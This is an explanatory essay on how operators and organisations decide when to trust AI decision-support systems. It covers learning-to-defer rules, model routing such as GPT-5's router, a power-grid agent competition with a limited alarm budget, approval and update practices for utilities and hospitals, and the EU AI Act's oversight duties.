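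Training can teach an operator where a model tends to fail. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes doing this before the model goes into use. The trainee works through selected cases in a setting that resembles the real job, and after each one she learns whether she was right and whether the AI was. The method assumes that people decide whether to rely on an AI by recalling similar past cases, so a few well-chosen examples could teach her more than an overall accuracy figure.

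A later paper from the same line of research, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), adds written rules about when to rely on the AI and tests the training on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in driving images. People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time, but people who used the AI without training were right only 77.2% of the time. If the person and the AI made errors independently, someone who always knew which to believe would be right about 96% of the time, because at least one of the two would be right that often.

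Trained participants relied on the AI 9% more in the driving task. Because the AI was no more accurate than they were, any gain has to come from relying on it in the right cases, such as blurred images. The paper concludes that its training can make teams more accurate, but the training made little difference in the second task, which used exam questions from many subjects. The AI scored about 20 percentage points higher than people on these questions. With or without the training, teams scored around 75%, slightly above the AI alone, probably because following the AI was already a good rule for most questions.

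Even a well-trained operator won't reconsider her trust at every recommendation. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which clinicians said they had no time to evaluate a tool that often and expected to settle the question beforehand, relying on randomised trials for much of the evaluation. This is a sensible division of labour in a clinic where patients are fairly similar from day to day, but it is riskier when conditions change during a shift, because the earlier judgement may no longer apply.

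### How software learns to defer

Learning to defer is a method for deciding which cases a model should handle and which it should pass to a person. In a decision-support system, deferring means that the software withholds its recommendation and asks the operator to work the case out herself. A basic version has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the model's answer, the person's unaided answer and the correct answer.
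2. Estimate how often each of them is wrong in different kinds of case.
3. Send each new case to whichever has the lower expected error.
4. Test the rule on cases that played no part in making it.

The table applies this to 100 invented switching decisions. The model is wrong 4% of the time on calm days and 30% of the time in storms. The dispatcher is wrong 10% of the time on calm days and 15% of the time in storms.

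| | Cases | Model's errors | Dispatcher's errors | Errors under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm days | 80 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.2 (model decides) |
| Storms | 20 | 6 | 3 | 3 (dispatcher decides) |
| Total | 100 | 9.2 | 11 | 6.2 |

The model is better overall than the dispatcher, but passing the storm cases to her removes a third of its errors. The rule can also include the harm of interrupting her. Each storm case she takes avoids 0.15 errors on average, so deferring is worthwhile only if an interruption does less harm than 0.15 errors.

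*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a more elaborate version, which trains the model and the deferral rule together so that the model can concentrate on the cases it will keep. This may reduce the team's errors further, but it may also make the model worse on storm cases, which matters if the dispatcher is ever unavailable.

The method relies on the person's error rate being known and stable, and it may be neither. A storm tends to produce many hard cases at once. If 20 arrive together and the dispatcher's error rate rises from 15% to 35%, she makes seven errors where the model would have made six. Her skill may also change if she stops practising on ordinary cases. The first step is also difficult because a control room that has used a model for years may have few records of what its dispatchers would have decided without it.

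A simple form of deferral already exists in radiology. BoneXpert, software that estimates the age of a child's bones from an X-ray, rejects images it classifies as unsuitable. Browne and colleagues report a survey in which 48% of radiologists said this feature was important to their trust in the software. Rejecting a poor image is easier than recognising an unusual patient from a good image, so the survey provides little evidence about harder kinds of deferral.

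### Routing between language models

Routing applies the same idea to a choice between models. A router estimates which of several language models will handle a request best, usually counting cost and delay as well as errors. If a small model answers a simple question almost as well as a large one, the router can save money by using the small one. Black's wargame software similarly chose between behaviour models by predicting the score each would achieve.

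OpenAI brought routing to a very large number of users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it partly on how often users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. The first two signals are proxies for correctness, because a user may prefer a wrong answer that arrives quickly and sounds confident.

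The router failed for part of launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Both models still worked, but people judged the whole system by the answers they got. Within about a week, OpenAI let paying users choose between automatic routing, the fast model and the reasoning model. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn automatic routing for users on its free and cheapest plans, who would now get the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning model. A control room has different priorities from a consumer service, but its operators would also want to see which model answered and to be able to change it.

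### A grid agent with a limited number of alarms

A system must be able to request help when it needs it, without doing so too often. *Learning to run a power network with trust* describes a 2021 competition, with 100 participants, in which this was part of the task. Each software agent ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected about one line a day. The agent could raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its actions, and had to specify which of three areas was in danger.

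The designers represented the operator's attention as a budget with a maximum of 3 units. Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day while the agent stays silent. An agent can therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but must then wait about 16 hours before it can send another.

Timing matters as well. An alarm counts if it comes between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, and ideally 35 minutes before. A later one leaves the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one is too vague. The published results fit this formula:

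alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((minutes before blackout − 35) / 25)²)

The agent loses a third of the score if it names the wrong area.

| Alarm before the blackout | Right area | Wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
| 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| No valid alarm | −200 | −200 |

The formula printed in the paper lacks the square. With that formula, an alarm raised 20 minutes ahead in the wrong area would score 27 points, but the paper's results show 42.7. Avoiding a blackout always earns 100. The alarm score made up 30% of an agent's total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

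The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and had a blackout in the other eight. The winner gave valid warning of five of its blackouts, and the runner-up of four. Judging by the scores, eight of those nine warnings named the wrong area. Most of the blackouts without valid warning came soon after the loss of a high-voltage line, when the agents raised the alarm too late.

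The winner planned up to 20 minutes ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence of actions that would clear an overload. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads, and 10% of the time its budget was too low to raise an alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one scenario, the runner-up used its last alarm more than an hour before the blackout.

The score does not directly penalise false alarms. The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in the time it ran the grid, and gave valid warning of only five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have been reasonable, because the agent then rescued the grid. But a dispatcher who stopped work for 80 alarms and saw five blackouts might well start ignoring them.

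Further tests suggest that a more capable agent can be harder to supervise. In 24 longer scenarios, the researchers found that a simple alarm rule gave valid warning of 14 blackouts with an agent that never acted, but only 10 with an agent that took corrective action. Making the rule check for possible line losses in advance raised these figures to 21 for the passive agent and 13 for the active one. An overload is a much weaker sign of trouble when the agent may be about to fix it than when nobody will act.

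No human operator took part, and the alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. The competition therefore measured whether warnings came at a potentially useful time, not whether anyone could have used them to prevent a blackout. The budget is also a rough model of attention, because it recovers at the same rate on a quiet night as during a storm, when a real dispatcher has the least attention to spare.

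### The operator must trust the selector too

If software chooses the model, the operator still faces the problem of deployment trust, because they must decide whether to trust the selection software. That software has its own training data and validity range, and it can fail in conditions its designers did not foresee.

In the example of the 100 switching decisions, the rule recognised every storm. If it instead mistook a quarter of the storm cases for calm ones, the expected errors would rise from 6.2 to about 7, still fewer than either the model or the dispatcher would make alone. But the dispatcher would see no alert for the five missed cases, and might take that to mean the model is reliable. She might have been more careful without a selector.

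Like a novelty detector, a selector can fail along with the model if it relies on the same data. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US Idaho National Laboratory, recommends backups with different designs and describes "watchdog" software that some utilities use to monitor an AI's input data and processing time. This software can detect a broken sensor, but not a wrong answer that the model gives from good data.

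A control room could check a selector by occasionally sending the dispatcher a random case that the selector would have left to the model. If she finds errors in these cases more often than expected, the selector is leaving too many faulty cases to the model. Writing the known limits as fixed rules, such as "never use model A with two lines out", would also help, so that a learned selector can't override them.

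### What should an organisation approve?

An organisation can do some of this work before anyone is under pressure. It should approve a model for a specific use, not in general. For example, it might approve model A for forecasting line loads up to five hours ahead with at most one line out of service. The dispatcher can then tell when the approval doesn't cover her situation, even if she doesn't know how the model works.

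Stewart and colleagues recommend matching human oversight to the consequences of an error. They would let an AI write outage messages to customers without supervision, but not operate a transmission circuit breaker unsupervised. They suggest running a new system alongside human decision-makers for some months, then letting it recommend actions for approval, and automating particular functions only after it meets clear criteria. Their example criterion, that 99% of recommendations prove correct, would be too weak for rare but disastrous errors, since a system could meet it while making the wrong recommendation in every severe storm.

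Stewart and colleagues note that there is no standard way to test whether an AI is safe to use on a grid in all situations, so each utility has to judge for itself. Smaller utilities often buy their tools and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. They could at least test a product on their own past cases. The same kind of local validation would have helped many hospitals with the first Epic sepsis model.

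Clinical experience suggests that local validation should continue after launch and that its results should be shared with the people who use the model. Browne and colleagues recommend telling clinicians how an AI has performed at their own hospital. They describe how the team behind Sepsis Watch, another sepsis-warning system, arranged monthly meetings with emergency-department leaders, trained nurses during the first two weeks of a pilot, and changed the workflow after a month of feedback. An outside board monitored safety during the trial.

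Browne and colleagues also recommend a "clinical champion", a respected insider who promotes the system to other staff. A champion could help a good tool overcome unreasonable resistance, but a persuasive one could also get a bad tool accepted. The outside safety board is a better example for an approval process to follow, because its members can stop a trial and have no stake in the tool's success.

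Approval should also cover what happens when the model is unavailable. Stewart and colleagues recommend that every system have a manual override and return control to people or simple rules when its confidence is low or its output is out of bounds. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill say armed forces must keep structures that can work without AI, since an enemy may destroy the system or undermine trust in it. A written fallback is of little use if staff have forgotten how to carry it out, so a control room that relies on an AI every day has to schedule some days without it.

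### When the model is updated

An update can make a model more accurate and still cause trouble for an experienced operator. Suppose the old version gets 80 of 1,000 test cases wrong, and the new version corrects 45 of those errors but introduces 25 new ones, for a total of 60. The 25 new errors are in cases where the operator has learned to trust the model. She may also waste time checking the 45 cases that the new version gets right.

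An organisation that renews its approval should therefore compare the two versions case by case, as well as on average, and tell operators what has changed. Stewart and colleagues also recommend telling operators when a model's behaviour changes, and retraining or re-validating the model periodically, perhaps every year or after major changes to the grid. A new solar farm, for example, can make an unchanged forecasting model out of date. Drift monitoring can prompt an earlier review.

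Balis and O'Neill propose the idea of "continuing trustworthiness" for AI, based on aviation, where aircraft need continuing airworthiness checks after they enter service. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because wear develops gradually in known parts of an aircraft, whereas a software update can change a model's behaviour everywhere overnight. An operator therefore needs to know which version she is using, and the organisation needs to be able to restore the previous one.

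### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides some of this work between providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, three articles matter most here:

- Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it was tested for, and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy.
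- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data suit the purpose.

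By requiring instructions, Article 13 comes close to requiring a validity range. The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, although the provider can have some planned changes assessed in advance.

The Act lists particular uses within energy and mobility as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, although Mussi and colleagues describe the sectors themselves as high-risk. A tool that only helps a dispatcher compare costs might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. Mussi and colleagues also say it is an open question how far people can effectively oversee such systems. Even if the law requires that a dispatcher be able to override a model, she may not have time to work out whether she should.

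These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. *The National Law Review* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These articles therefore don't apply to a military headquarters choosing between AI advisers, and its own organisation has to set equivalent rules. The Act still covers a grid operator whose lines supply a military base, because the operator's system is not used exclusively for military purposes.

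### Is organisational trust the hardest part?

Balis and O'Neill call trust at the organisational level the "most difficult, and arguably most critical" of their five trust points. They argue that armed forces that add AI without changing how they make decisions will only digitise their existing procedures. Their evidence includes Exercise Joint Protector 2021, in which a British headquarters used AI decision-support tools. The headquarters began with a structure meant for high-intensity warfare and had to change to one better suited to working with other agencies. The exercise also revealed weaknesses in the traditional division into staff branches. Balis and O'Neill add that, more than four years after the Ministry of Defence published its own proposals for new headquarters, little had come of some of them.

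The exercise shows that the headquarters' structure didn't suit the task, but it doesn't show that AI was the reason. A headquarters organised for a major war might struggle to work with civilian agencies even without AI. Another example suggests that AI can bring useful gains before any deep reform. A British armoured brigade that tried AI on an operational deployment completed parts of its planning ten times as fast, according to an officer interviewed for the paper. That figure doesn't show whether the plans were as good.

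Mussi and colleagues put more weight on the design of the system. They want interfaces that fit how operators think, models that people can understand, and guarantees of minimum performance in rare situations. They argue that people who only supervise automation lose vigilance quickly and skill gradually, so designers should give operators an active role, such as directing several AI agents. But they acknowledge that evidence about how transparency affects operators' performance is limited. Like *Trust in AI*, their paper consists of arguments and proposals. Finding out whether the organisation or the interface matters more would take an experiment that changed each separately, and neither paper reports one.

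The cases in earlier sections support different answers. The Air Force's targeting program needed a better model, whereas the loss of the Tornado and the trouble with the first Epic sepsis model involved faults in both the software and the organisations that used it.

Reorganising a headquarters may well be harder than improving a screen, because it threatens people's rank and habits, but that doesn't mean it would improve decisions more. Which matters most probably depends on what an organisation can change. A large grid operator with its own developers can work on the model, the interface and the rules for using them. A small utility that buys a finished product can do little about the model or the interface, so its best protection is to test the product on its own cases and limit what staff may use it for.
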